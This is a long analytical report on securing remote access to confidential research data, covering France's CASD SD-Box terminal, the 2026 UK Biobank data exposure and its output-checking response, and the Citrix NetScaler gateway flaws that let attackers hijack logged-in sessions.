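Photographing a screen with a phone is much better suited to stealing a few valuable records, such as one company's accounts or a famous person's medical history, than to copying a large dataset. If a screen shows 40 rows of a table, photographing a million records would take 25,000 pictures. Video would be quicker, but someone would still have to turn the footage back into data. The researcher can also summarise the data first, and one photograph of the summary table may include results that an output check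 would have refused.

A hardware key would remove the need for the phone. It is a small device with no camera that plugs into the laptop and answers a mathematical challenge from the login page, using a secret that never leaves the key. ONS could then ban phones without exception, and Safe Room staff could treat any phone on a desk as a breach.

The hardware key would also protect against false login pages. A criminal can set up such a page, wait for a researcher to type in a code, and use that code on the real page before it expires. The key's answer is tied to the address of the website that requested it, so an answer given to a false page does not work on the real one. However, someone has to buy, distribute and replace the keys, and a researcher can lend one to a colleague. In a private home, the key would do almost nothing to prevent photographs, because the ban on phones would still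 depend on the researcher's promise.

### The SD-Box in France

The Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD) gives researchers remote access to detailed French records on tax, health, employment, education and justice. INSEE, the national statistical institute, created it in 2010 with Genes, a group of statistics and economics schools. Foreign remote access systems required software on workstations that the data service did not control. CASD's director, Kamel Gadouche, argued in *Le Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD)* (2019) that this gave too little security and caused constant trouble with installation and maintenance. According to CASD's *SD-Box*, the team visited several foreign centres before rejecting the software approach, and expected that supporting fingerprint readers on a mixture of other people's computers would become a "nightmare".

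CASD therefore designed its own terminal, the SD-Box, for which INSEE filed a patent application in 2009. It is a small unit with built-in smart card and fingerprint readers. The host institution provides a screen, a keyboard, a mouse, electricity and a network connection. The SD-Box displays a desktop that runs at CASD, on a separate virtual server for each project. The host leaves the box on day and night so CASD can update it automatically.

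A new user attends an online session of about three hours, takes a ten-question quiz, and then goes to CASD to give fingerprints and collect a smart card. According to CASD's *Guide utilisateur* (2026), the researcher logs in by inserting the card, entering a PIN, selecting a project and placing a finger on the reader. The login does not involve a phone. Someone who loses the card has to return to CASD in person for another.

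Fingerprints need careful storage because people cannot change them after a theft. According to the 2026 guide, CASD's servers hold the minutiae, the ridge details that a reader compares, in encrypted form, and the decryption key exists only on the user's card. CASD's staff therefore cannot read the fingerprint data, and a thief who copied the server's files would also need each user's card. CASD's *FAQ* is less exact and describes the card as containing a recording of the fingerprint.

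The box connects to CASD through an encrypted tunnel. One of its error messages refers to SSTP, a protocol that uses the same encryption as secure websites. The host must register the public IP address, or range of addresses, that the box will connect from. This ties the box to an institution's network, though not to a particular room. A successful login requires a registered host, an authenticated and up-to-date box, a card with its PIN, a matching fingerprint and a valid account.

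The desktop does not let users reach the internet, print, or copy and paste to the outside. Gadouche wrote that users have no technical means of retrieving a file from the box. CASD makes them promise to connect only a screen, a keyboard and a mouse to the box, but it does not say that the box's physical ports are electronically disabled. This matters little as long as CASD's server sends the box only a picture, because there would be no file to copy to a USB stick.

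*Données sensibles pour la recherche scientifique* (Gadouche, 2025) reports 1,956 active user accounts in May 2025 and 1,417 SD-Boxes in operation. The number of users is close to that of the ONS service, so such hardware can work at national scale. The French service needs many boxes, about one for every 1.4 accounts, even though several people can share one.

CASD's *Price List*, whose rates date from January 2023, lists a subsidised charge to research institutions of €37 a month for each box, or €53 without the subsidy. The basic package costs another €253 a month and covers one user, a small server and 20 output checks over the life of the project. At the subsidised rate, one researcher with one box therefore costs €3,480 a year, and the minimum term is twelve months. Each additional user adds between €22 and €39 a month, and students and postdoctoral researchers get discounts. A host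 that damages a box or fails to return it pays €827.

Tritah (2024), in *Le Centre d'Accés Sécurité aux Données*, called this relatively expensive for social science laboratories, which have to budget for it. They can suspend a subscription while a paper is under review. The terminal accounts for only €444 of the €3,480, and most of the rest pays for things that any TRE has to provide, such as servers and staff to check outputs. Researchers pay nothing for AOC at Dundee or York, but their universities still pay for managed laptops, a VPN and people to run them.

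The French system, CASD, does not allow home working, and its boxes must be kept in a lockable office on the premises of a legal entity. But researchers can use most of its public statistics from anywhere in the European Union on the same terms as in France, and can work from the United States and Canada with some of the data under extra conditions. ONS allows work at home but never abroad. Shared European data protection law probably explains part of this difference. Control of the terminal may also make distance less of a concern, since a box in Warsaw has the same software and login as one in Paris.

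### What a sealed terminal changes

A managed laptop is still a general-purpose computer, which the researcher also uses to read email, open attachments and join video calls. Malicious software that gets past the university's defences can record the screen and keyboard during a session. The researcher can also take a screenshot out of habit or share the wrong window in a meeting. The SD-Box does none of these other jobs, which removes the usual routes by which malicious software gets in and prevents most accidental copying. Its updates come from one organisation that knows what the device protects, whereas British researchers depend on the diligence of each employer's IT department.

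The box makes it harder to use someone else's account. In Britain, a researcher could tell a colleague the password and read out the login code over the phone, although the colleague would still need a suitable device. At CASD, the colleague would need the card, the PIN and the researcher's fingerprint, so the researcher would have to be there. Someone far away can also operate a laptop through remote control software, and American prosecutors have brought cases over company-managed laptops that impostors used from abroad. A terminal on which users cannot install programs prevents this kind of remote control.

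Neither the fingerprint check nor the box can detect who is looking at the screen after login. The user can invite a colleague to sit down, or walk away and leave the card in the reader. CASD requires users to remove the card even for a short absence. Calculations continue on the server while they are gone, which makes the rule easier to follow because users don't lose work by obeying it.

Users can still photograph the screen. CASD forbids this even when the screen shows no data, and users may photograph an error message only if CASD asks them to in writing. The broad ban avoids arguments about whether an image contained anything confidential, but like the British phone rule, it relies on users to comply. The host also supplies the monitor and keyboard, and the box probably cannot distinguish an ordinary monitor from equipment that records or relays the picture.

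The terminal does not restrict what researchers can export as approved results. Staff normally check exports within one or two working days, and Marquier (2025), in *Le CASD*, reported nearly 6,000 checked outputs. But some data owners allow automatic exports, in which the researcher fills in a declaration, software applies limits such as file size and frequency, and the file leaves before anyone has read it. The data owner may inspect it later. In 2019, Gadouche gave health data as an example and said that CASD kept copies for five years for such inspections. A dishonest researcher on one of these projects could use automatic exports to remove records, up to the limits, and a later inspection could identify the researcher but not recover the records.

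Central control also concentrates risk, because a serious flaw in the SD-Box or in CASD's central systems could affect every user at once. In Britain, a badly run university endangers its own researchers' projects.

CASD cannot supervise the room remotely, so it is planning inspections. Its *Visits to SD-Box hosting sites* announces visits to check where each box stands, which way the screen faces and whether anyone has tampered with the unit. For health data, CASD also offers session recording as part of a security option that costs €32 per user per month. A recording can help investigators trace a leak, but like a server log, it cannot show someone photographing the screen with a phone.

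### Breaches and audits

There is little public evidence of how often these rules fail. In ONS's *FOI reference*, a 2026 reply to a freedom of information request, the office refused to state how many times malicious outsiders had gained access to its systems in each year from 2022 to 2025, arguing that the figures could expose weaknesses. It also withheld the results of its simulated phishing tests on staff, but reported that it had detected no ransomware attempts. The request covered the whole of ONS, so a full answer would not have given separate figures for the Secure Research Service, or counted researchers who worked from the wrong address or kept a phone on the desk. No public count of breaches of the Secure Research Service appears to exist. Ife and Clarke describe SecureLab's penalties but not how often the UK Data Service has imposed them.

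CASD can show more outside approval. It holds certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, the international standards for managing information security and privacy. In 2025, Gadouche reported that it was the first data hosting service to obtain official certification under the European Union's data protection law. Such certificates show that an organisation manages its risks systematically, but not that a particular terminal withstands attack. Audits of the technology provide more direct evidence of that. According to Gadouche, several specialist firms had examined the design by 2019 and all had stressed its very high level of security, but he gave none of their detailed findings, and as CASD's director he had an interest in a favourable summary.

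## UK Biobank in 2026: a download block that did not cover derived files

ONS and CASD publish little about how their controls fail, but UK Biobank has published much more, after an anonymous researcher found its data for sale in April 2026. The charity recruited 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and it lets researchers around the world study their health records, questionnaires, scans and genomes. Sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba, were offering individual participants' records, without names or addresses. The charity's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) released the committee's findings in June.

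UK Biobank believes people altered the records inside its cloud platform, the Research Analysis Platform, and then exported them. The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied but not of files researchers had made themselves, and nobody checked what those files contained before download.

### A platform in the browser

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data with direct identifiers removed. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, which required it to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended, normally after three years. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

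Whole genomes made downloading impractical, because the sequences of 500,000 people take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes). UK Biobank therefore bought a cloud platform in 2020. The American company DNAnexus developed it, with infrastructure from Amazon Web Services, according to UK Biobank's *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*. The platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021, and for three years they could still download data as well.

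Researchers reach the platform through a web browser. The tutorial *Work Effectively on the UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform (UKB RAP)* teaches them to use JupyterLab and RStudio, two programs for writing code and viewing results. As with a remote desktop, the computing happens on a distant server. But a pixel-only desktop sends a picture of a table, while a web program like JupyterLab sends the table's text for the browser to draw, so the researcher's device receives a little of the actual data whenever a table appears. The larger difference is that the platform offered file downloads as an ordinary function and used permissions to limit them, while pixel-only streaming removes that function from the session.

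| | Pixel-only desktop with an output check | UK Biobank's platform, August 2024 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the researcher's device | Images of the screen | Web pages with text, tables and figures |
| Files supplied by the data holder | No download | No download, apart from exemptions |
| Files the researcher creates | Leave only after a check | Direct download |
| What keeps records out of the results | A person or program examines each file | The researcher's contract and training |
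| Login | MFA | Password; MFA compulsory from June 2025 |

The committee's description of the platform mentions neither an IP allowlist nor managed devices. UK Biobank relied more on controls over people. Its staff checked each applicant's background and affiliation, ran names through sanctions-checking software, and required researchers to take a training course before they could open the data.

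### The mark on supplied files

In July 2024, UK Biobank told researchers that new data would be available only on the platform, with limited exceptions. It cited the growing scale of the data and the need for more secure control. The genome files had never been downloadable, and UK Biobank extended the same technical control to everything else it supplied. New project workspaces came with every supplied file marked as non-downloadable. DNAnexus then marked the supplied files in thousands of existing workspaces too, finishing in August 2024.

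The platform still let researchers download files they had created, because they needed to export the summary statistics and figures that journals require. The mark on a supplied file did not carry over to new files made from it. A researcher's program could read the supplied records and write a new file, which the platform would treat as a result whether it held a single average or a row for every participant.

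UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* forbids researchers to download any individual-level data, including variables they generate on the platform, and allows only summary results. The software enforced this rule only for the files UK Biobank supplied. For files that researchers derived, UK Biobank relied on them not to present individual-level records as summary results.

Extending the download block to every file derived from the records would have stopped the thefts, but it would also have blocked every legitimate result, because all results are derived from them. A table of averages and a copy of the records can have the same origin, author and file format. Telling them apart requires examining their contents, which is the purpose of an output check.

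The whole-genome data seem to have been much safer, though probably not mainly because of the mark. UK Biobank never released those files for download, even to researchers with an exemption, so there are no old copies on university servers. Their size also makes bulk removal slow and conspicuous, whereas the committee describes the exported data as tabular, and tables are far smaller. A small file derived from the genomes would have been checked no more than one derived from the questionnaires.

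An airlock was technically possible on a browser platform like UK Biobank's. Our Future Health, another large British health study, runs its TRE on DNAnexus software and reviews every file that researchers want to move into or out of a restricted project, according to its *Importing and Exporting Files Through the Airlock*. A pixel-only desktop would have failed in much the same way as UK Biobank's platform if its users could release their own results unchecked. Blocking the clipboard, as the Turing does, would have made no difference to files that users were allowed to download.

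### The listings

On 14 April 2026 a researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank anonymously to say that its data were for sale. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. The great majority offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records.

One listing advertised tabular data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. UK Biobank compared the screenshots with its own systems and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale.

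Another listing was traced to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had gained access through a registered researcher's account. A company that UK Biobank employs to monitor the internet obtained an extract of the listed data, which included some health outcomes.

In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that UK Biobank later examined came from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee had no clear explanation for the screenshot. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner from further access but may revisit the decision when the investigation ends.

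After the story became public, another anonymous report accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the sample it received to a project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

None of UK Biobank's existing measures for detecting exposed data had picked up the listings. DNAnexus monitored for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but raised alerts only after the activity had happened. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the email.

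### Borrowed accounts

In the Xiangya and Tongji cases, UK Biobank had applied its background checks, sanctions screening and training to the account holders, but other people used the accounts. The committee did not establish whether the account holders had lent their logins or the others had taken them without asking.

MFA was optional on the platform until June 2025. UK Biobank told researchers in *Enable Two-Factor Authentication on UKB-RAP by Monday 23rd June* (2025) that they would need a code from an authenticator app, which generates a new code every 30 seconds. DNAnexus' *2FA for UKB-RAP* gives the starting date as 24 June 2025.

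Nobody has published the dates of the exports, so it is unclear whether the rule applied to them. Until August 2024, researchers could download most tabular data openly and had no need to disguise them as results. So if the data left in the way that UK Biobank believes, they probably left between August 2024 and April 2026. MFA was compulsory for roughly the second half of that period.

MFA might not have stopped either person, since colleagues in the same hospital can easily pass on a code. It would have been a greater obstacle if the unregistered users had obtained only a password, and a fingerprint reader like CASD's would have been harder to get round in either case. DNAnexus promises users that no attacker can enter an account without the code, but an attacker who steals a session that is already logged in doesn't need one.

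Honest users found the new login tiresome. Joshua Atkins, in *Can you please do something with the two-Factor Authentication*, asked UK Biobank for trusted devices or a longer time before automatic logout, because he kept having to log back in while his scripts ran. UK Biobank's staff replied that they did not control the multi-factor authentication settings or the session timeouts, so the charity had left these decisions about access to its participants' data to its supplier.

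### What rests on the hospitals' word

UK Biobank could verify that the data were real and identify the projects they belonged to. It gives researchers pseudonymous identifiers in place of its own internal ones, and it can match a leaked record with what it issued to a project. Like a watermark, this lets investigators identify the right group of people, but not which person took the data, when or by what route.

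The committee relied heavily on the lead researchers and their institutions for those details, and it acknowledged that it had little opportunity to check what they said. The lead researcher at Xiangya gave the account of the unregistered postgraduate, and the lead researcher at Tongji gave the account of the temporary employee. Both accounts blame people outside the approved team. They may well be true, but a hospital facing a ban would have a reason to prefer them. Tongji also reported that it had inspected all the storage devices the employee had used and found no other UK Biobank data.

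How the data got out is less certain than the committee's summary suggests. The summary attributes all three listings to records that someone modified and exported from the platform. But the Xiangya project had been running for years and also held data it had downloaded under the old rules, and the committee does not explain how it ruled out those copies as the source. In the Beijing case, the committee could not explain how the project's identifiers had reached the listing. The gap in the download block was real, since UK Biobank itself describes it, but it is not known how much of the data for sale passed through it.

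Logs could settle some of this. By June, UK Biobank had received archived records of platform activity going back to mid-2024 and had begun to review them, with a warning that they might be incomplete. The records should show when an account created and downloaded a large file, but not who was using the account.

UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought data through the listings. However, at least one seller handed data over, because that is how the monitoring company got its extract. The committee admitted that it did not know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a separate enquiry into whether a third party had committed a crime.

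### The closure

UK Biobank got the listings removed within about a week, with help from the British and Chinese governments. Alibaba set up automatic searches to catch new ones. A minister announced the incident on 23 April in the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026). That morning, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and terminated the running analyses.

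UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers and told them to expect the platform back in the first part of May. They were still waiting in the autumn. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and grants with fixed end dates, though most said they understood the need for the closure. UK Biobank paid for storage and the interrupted computing. It also stopped adding new data and postponed the next release to the first half of 2027 (UK Biobank, *When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

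Only 276 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw by 22 May, and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier press coverage of the data's use by researchers in China had led to 166 withdrawals.

The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* lists a limit on the size of files that researchers could export among the measures that accompanied the suspension. A size limit is quick to introduce and makes it harder to remove a large dataset in one go, but it is a poor test of whether a file is confidential. It would easily catch genome files because they are so large. However, a yes-or-no answer about one diagnosis for all 500,000 participants fits into about 63 kilobytes, less than many charts in a scientific paper.

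UK Biobank later chose a stricter rule for the reopening. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not download any results.

### Checking the outputs of 28,000 researchers

UK Biobank knew before the incident that it needed an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had one. It let researchers keep using hospital diagnoses and other health data without one. UK Biobank therefore accepted the risk of blocking supplied files without checking derived ones, and planned to close that gap in 2027.

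The reason was staffing, as UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time employees. CASD has about a fifteenth as many active accounts as UK Biobank has researchers on its mailing list. Many people on that list may rarely use the platform, but the difference helps explain why a process that works for CASD in France looked unaffordable to UK Biobank.

The charity set out its alternative two months before the tip-off, in UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), a tender with an estimated value of £2 million. It called manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible" for a resource that had produced over 20,000 publications, 5,000 of them in the past year. It also argued that human checkers are no failsafe. The software would have two parts:

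- A "Data Trust Engine" would examine each file with rules and adjustable thresholds and score how much it revealed about individuals.
- A "Researcher Behaviour Engine" would score the credibility of the researcher who wanted to export it.

Together they would rate each request green, amber or red. Green files would pass, red files would fail, and the researcher's score would help determine how people reviewed amber files.

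The behaviour score has a weakness: it would describe the account holder, even if someone else was using the account. If the Xiangya and Tongji hospitals told the truth, the software would have judged the exports partly on the good record of a colleague who was not making them. The file itself would still have to pass, and a plain table with a row for each participant should be rated red. Someone who disguised the records would have a better chance of an amber rating, where the colleague's good record might help.

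Trained AI models are harder to check. The committee warned that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce some of them, and asked for an urgent review of the risk. Nobody can tell by looking at a file of weights which records the model would reveal, so rules designed for tables offer little help.

An output check of either kind would close the direct route for derived files, but checkers and software both make mistakes, and users could still copy what they see on the screen. The committee was therefore too confident that, with a check in place, the incident "should no longer be possible".

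UK Biobank chose a supplier in May 2026 and published the contract details in August. The committee's summary gave early 2027 as the expected date for the automated system, while its detailed timetable had the decision engine being completed between April and June. In the meantime, UK Biobank planned to introduce a limited-capacity version of the manual check it had dismissed in its tender.

### Reopening

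In *UKB-RAP*, chief executive Rory Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions that had to be met first. Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletion of old data. UK Biobank was also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

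September passed, with researchers asking for news under Collins's announcement. On 22 October, Collins said an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November. The platform still needed approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data.

By the start of December, the closure had lasted more than seven months and the reopening seemed close or already under way. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a briefing on 16 December "with the dataset reopening", at which a UK Biobank staff member would explain the stages. There appears to be no public confirmation that researchers had regained access.

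The new controls cannot protect copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. In April 2026 about 1,200 unfinished projects still held such data legitimately, and UK Biobank expected the last of them to end by April 2027. Another 700 or so institutions had not confirmed deleting data from expired agreements. About 200 had exemptions from the download ban, which UK Biobank created partly because researchers who work on scans found that the platform lacked the tools they needed. Some researchers have also exposed records by accidentally including data files when they published analysis code on public sites like GitHub. Researchers have far less data to publish by mistake if a project's data never leave the platform.

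### Warnings and defences

Critics had described the weakness a year before the listings appeared. In April 2025 medConfidential (2025), a British group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, wrote to UK Biobank's leaders about a letter in which some of the platform's users warned that a malicious user could "trivially export data" in several ways. The users said that UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this. MedConfidential asked whether the platform met the "safe outputs" part of the Five Safes. In March 2026, a month before the tip-off, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking" and without an independent assessment.

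UK Biobank had an answer for each of the Five Safes. For "safe outputs", it cited its review of researchers' publications. This review can catch a paper that reveals too much, but it happens after the files have left the platform and covers only what researchers choose to publish, so it would miss stolen data that is never published.

When the minister announced the incident in April, the UK government said it would soon issue new guidance on controlling data from research studies. The committee also expects the platform to meet the health department's forthcoming guidelines for secure data environments. These rules will help only if they require a check before release, since UK Biobank had adopted the Five Safes and still let data leave without one.

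*UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (BioNews, 2026) calls the Oversight Committee independent, but the committee had ties to UK Biobank. Its chairman heads the charity's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives the Oversight Committee interviewed. It did have outside members and an outside risk expert, and it published findings that embarrassed the charity. But it was less well placed to judge whether UK Biobank should have stopped files from leaving the platform in 2024.

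Opinions differ most on how much harm the exposure could do. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, said that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. Rocher pointed to the Guardian's finding that two facts about a person can be enough to pick out their record. UK Biobank replies that the person in the Guardian's example cooperated, and that it knows of no participant who has been identified without cooperating. This is weak reassurance, because a stranger who used the data to identify a participant would have little reason to report it. medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026) goes further than Rocher, claiming that "it has all leaked". The committee's findings do not establish that, and the genome files were never distributed as downloads.

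UK Biobank defends its openness on the grounds that the science depended on it. It gives academic and commercial researchers from any country access on the same terms, unless sanctions apply, and credits its participants with making thousands of discoveries possible. The committee accepted that restricting access reduces the data's value for research, but still asked for "minimal tolerance" of security risks. MedConfidential itself calls UK Biobank a unique resource and supports the move away from downloads. Health Data Research UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* argues that good methods already exist but that Britain lacks system-wide oversight to ensure organisations follow them.

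The 20,000 publications support admitting many researchers, and most of the projects behind them probably used downloaded copies. They are weaker evidence for letting results leave the platform unchecked, where checking would have delayed each export by perhaps a day or two. If UK Biobank had paid for 80 checkers in 2024, some research would have been slower and the charity would have had less to spend on collecting data. Without them, it later had to stop everyone's work on the platform for more than half a year.

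## The Citrix gateway flaws of 2023 and 2025: entry after authentication

If the Chinese hospitals' accounts are correct, the people who exported UK Biobank's records got in with a colleague's login. In 2023 and 2025, intruders exploited two gateway flaws to take over remote sessions at other organisations without logging in. Both flaws were in NetScaler, a family of network appliances from the American software company Citrix. Large organisations use NetScaler to check people who connect from outside and pass them on to internal desktops and programs. Security researchers call the flaws CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966 in the public catalogue of software flaws) and CitrixBleed 2 (CVE-2025-5777).

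A gateway keeps logged-in users' session tokens so that it can recognise the token sent with each request. Both flaws could make NetScaler send pieces of its memory to people who had not logged in, and those pieces could include valid tokens, as Help Net Security's *Critical Citrix NetScaler bug fixed, upgrade ASAP! (CVE-2025-5777)* explains. Anyone who presented a stolen token took over a session whose owner had already passed MFA. According to a joint government advisory published by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), criminals entered "without a username, password, or access to MFA tokens".

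This makes the gateway a single point of failure. If it leaks its memory, everyone who is logged in is at risk, possibly including system managers, whereas a stolen password exposes only one researcher's account. Background checks, training, passwords and second factors do not help at that stage, because they all come before the gateway issues the token.

### From first attack to official warning

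Citrix disclosed the first flaw and released a fix on 10 October 2023, but attackers had been using it since at least August. CISA, the American government's cyber security agency, added the flaw to its public list of exploited flaws on 18 October. On 21 November, CISA (2023) issued a fuller warning with the FBI and the Australian centre. By then several groups were exploiting it, including affiliates of LockBit, a criminal operation that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom.

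Boeing reported that LockBit affiliates had used the flaw to enter its parts and distribution business. The cable company Comcast disclosed that intruders were in its systems from 16 to 19 October, within ten days of the fix, and that the breach affected nearly 36 million people. In mid-November the security researcher Yutaka Sejiyama still found more than 10,400 vulnerable servers on the internet.

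Citrix disclosed the second flaw on 17 June 2025, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-5777, CVE-2025-6543*, and released the fix with no sign that anyone was exploiting it. GreyNoise, a company that observes attacks through decoy systems, traced the first attempts to 23 June. CISA added the flaw to its list on 10 July and gave federal agencies one day to fix it.

| | CitrixBleed | CitrixBleed 2 |
|---|---|---|
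| First known exploitation | August 2023 | 23 June 2025 |
| Disclosure and fix | 10 October 2023 | 17 June 2025 |
| CISA lists it as exploited | 18 October 2023 | 10 July 2025 |
| Systems exposed | More than 10,400 still vulnerable in mid-November | About 56,500 reachable from the internet, fixed or not |
| Victims | Boeing and Comcast, among others | Few public confirmations |

The figure of 56,500 comes from Secure Blink, a security news site, and the number of vulnerable systems must have been smaller. Arctic Wolf, a security company, cites a count of 11.5 million attempts to exploit the second flaw, 40% of them against financial firms. Most such attempts are automated, so the count is weak evidence of how many succeeded. *US, UK warn of exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day bugs* (Greig, 2026) attributes hundreds of breaches to the two flaws together.

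The best-documented NetScaler break-in of 2025 probably involved a flaw other than CitrixBleed 2. In July the Dutch public prosecution service took all its internal systems offline (DutchNews.nl, *Prosecution department goes offline due to software “weakness”*, 2025). Staff could work only in the office, without the internet, and prosecutors were told to download their documents before hearings. Although Techzine and others linked the incident to CitrixBleed 2, the official inquiry called it a zero-day attack, meaning that the attackers used a flaw before a fix existed. That fits another NetScaler flaw, CVE-2025-6543, which the Dutch cyber security centre found attackers had been using since early May.

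*Citrix‑lek OM kwam door capaciteitsgebrek, 'oude meuk' en afwezige ict-monitoring* (van der Beek, 2026) reports the inquiry's finding that the service had run crucial systems, including NetScaler, for years without any monitoring. The service had planned to introduce monitoring but lacked the staff. The inquiry's chairman thought the shutdown was wise, although it delayed court cases.

### Why patching did not end the break-ins

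A patch for a memory leak stops the gateway from exposing more tokens but does not cancel the ones attackers already hold. The gateway's list of valid sessions can survive the update, in which case the updated software still accepts stolen tokens. A stolen token works until it expires, the legitimate user logs out or an administrator ends the session.

In 2023 many organisations patched their gateways without ending existing sessions. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident response company, said this had led to espionage and ransomware attacks, according to Secure Blink. On 22 November that year HC3 (2023), the US health department's cyber security centre, told hospitals to upgrade and to end every type of session.

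Citrix's advice was narrower in 2025, when its security bulletin recommended ending two kinds of virtual desktop session after the upgrade. Arctic Wolf reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had named the flaw CitrixBleed 2, pointed out that it could also leak tokens for other kinds of session. An administrator could therefore install the fix, follow the bulletin exactly and still leave an intruder logged in. Two older versions had no fix because Citrix no longer supported them.

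Ending every session also does not remove an intruder who has already created a new account or installed a program on a machine behind the gateway. Operators therefore need to search for signs of entry, which is difficult without logs from before the patch. Attackers were still trying to exploit the second flaw in early September 2026. GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, shows attempts against decoy systems at a higher daily rate than the average for the previous three months.

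### More serious flaws in 2026

Attackers exploited another memory leak in NetScaler from 27 March 2026. TechRadar's *Critical Citrix NetScaler flaw gets official patch warning from CISA* reported about 30,000 exposed systems, and Channel Dive reported that officials feared a repeat of 2023. On 30 June Citrix fixed six more flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). One of them could also leak memory, and NHS England's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2026-8451 in Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* judged further exploitation "almost certain". Help Net Security's *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)* reported that another of the six was on CISA's list of exploited flaws by 26 August.

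The September attacks were worse. *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had been bypassing the login through one flaw since at least 3 September. On 27 September Citrix disclosed two more flaws that let outsiders run their own commands on the gateway. The Dutch cyber security centre said one of these gave attackers full control of the gateway and direct access to the network behind it (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks*).

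Full control of the gateway is more dangerous than a stolen token, which gives an intruder one person's session and permissions. An intruder with full control may be able to collect passwords as people type them and tokens as the gateway issues them, and to connect to any internal machine that trusts the gateway. Ending all sessions doesn't solve this, because the intruder can take the new ones. Patching may not remove programs that the intruder has left behind. For this reason, Jones (2026), in *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification*, tells customers to check for a break-in before they upgrade.

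Fast patching could not have protected the earliest victims. The first known attacks came at least three weeks before the fix, and Mandiant found dozens of hacked organisations in North America and Europe, some in education (Whittaker, 2026, *Assume compromise*). Citrix took nearly two days to confirm rumours of the attacks, so operators who had heard the rumours had to decide without official information whether to disconnect (Kapko, 2026, *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings*). Some Dutch hospitals disconnected on the national centre's advice, which cut patients off from their online records (Darroch, 2026, *Hospitals block access to patients’ records after cyber threat*).

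Kapko reports more than 50,000 exposed systems on 27 September, and Whittaker reports at least 21,000 on 1 October. Some owners had taken their gateways offline in between, but the organisations that made the counts probably also used different methods. In early October another flaw let attackers crash gateways that had every available update.

By late September 2026, CISA had added Citrix flaws to its list 26 times since late 2021, five of them in 2026. This is partly because so many organisations use the product, but other makers' gateways have the same basic problem. Mandiant, quoted in Greig (2026), *US, Australia warn of latest Citrix vulnerability after NetScaler advisory*, explains that gateways and firewalls attract attackers because they face the internet, often handle login details and are out of reach of the security software that monitors ordinary computers.

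### No TRE is publicly known to have been breached this way

sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a handbook on protecting statistical data, names Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands as countries whose statistical offices chose Citrix for researchers' access. The Netherlands has since switched suppliers. The chapter doesn't establish which offices had a vulnerable NetScaler gateway in 2023 or 2025, since Citrix also sells virtual desktop software that can run behind other gateways.

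There appears to be no public report of an intruder entering a TRE through either CitrixBleed flaw, or through the NetScaler flaws of 2026. This is only modest reassurance, because some operators keep such incidents secret, as the ONS does with its figures on intrusions. A hijacked session also appears in the logs under a legitimate researcher's name, so an operator could easily overlook it. CBS, the Dutch statistical office, publishes a record of outages that includes an expired certificate in January 2026 and no intrusion, but the record is meant to tell researchers when the service is down.

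An intruder with a stolen token would get less from a TRE than from an ordinary company. In a pixel-only session, the intruder faces the same blocked clipboard, disabled file transfer and output check as the researcher. They can still see the screen and record it from another country, where rules about rooms and phones have no effect. The researcher's contract would not deter them either, because they have not signed one.

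An intruder who controls the gateway could bypass the pixel-only setting, which governs only what the desktop sends through its display connection. If the gateway can also reach the file store over the internal network, the intruder may be able to copy records from there without opening a desktop.

### Codes, hardware keys and stolen tokens

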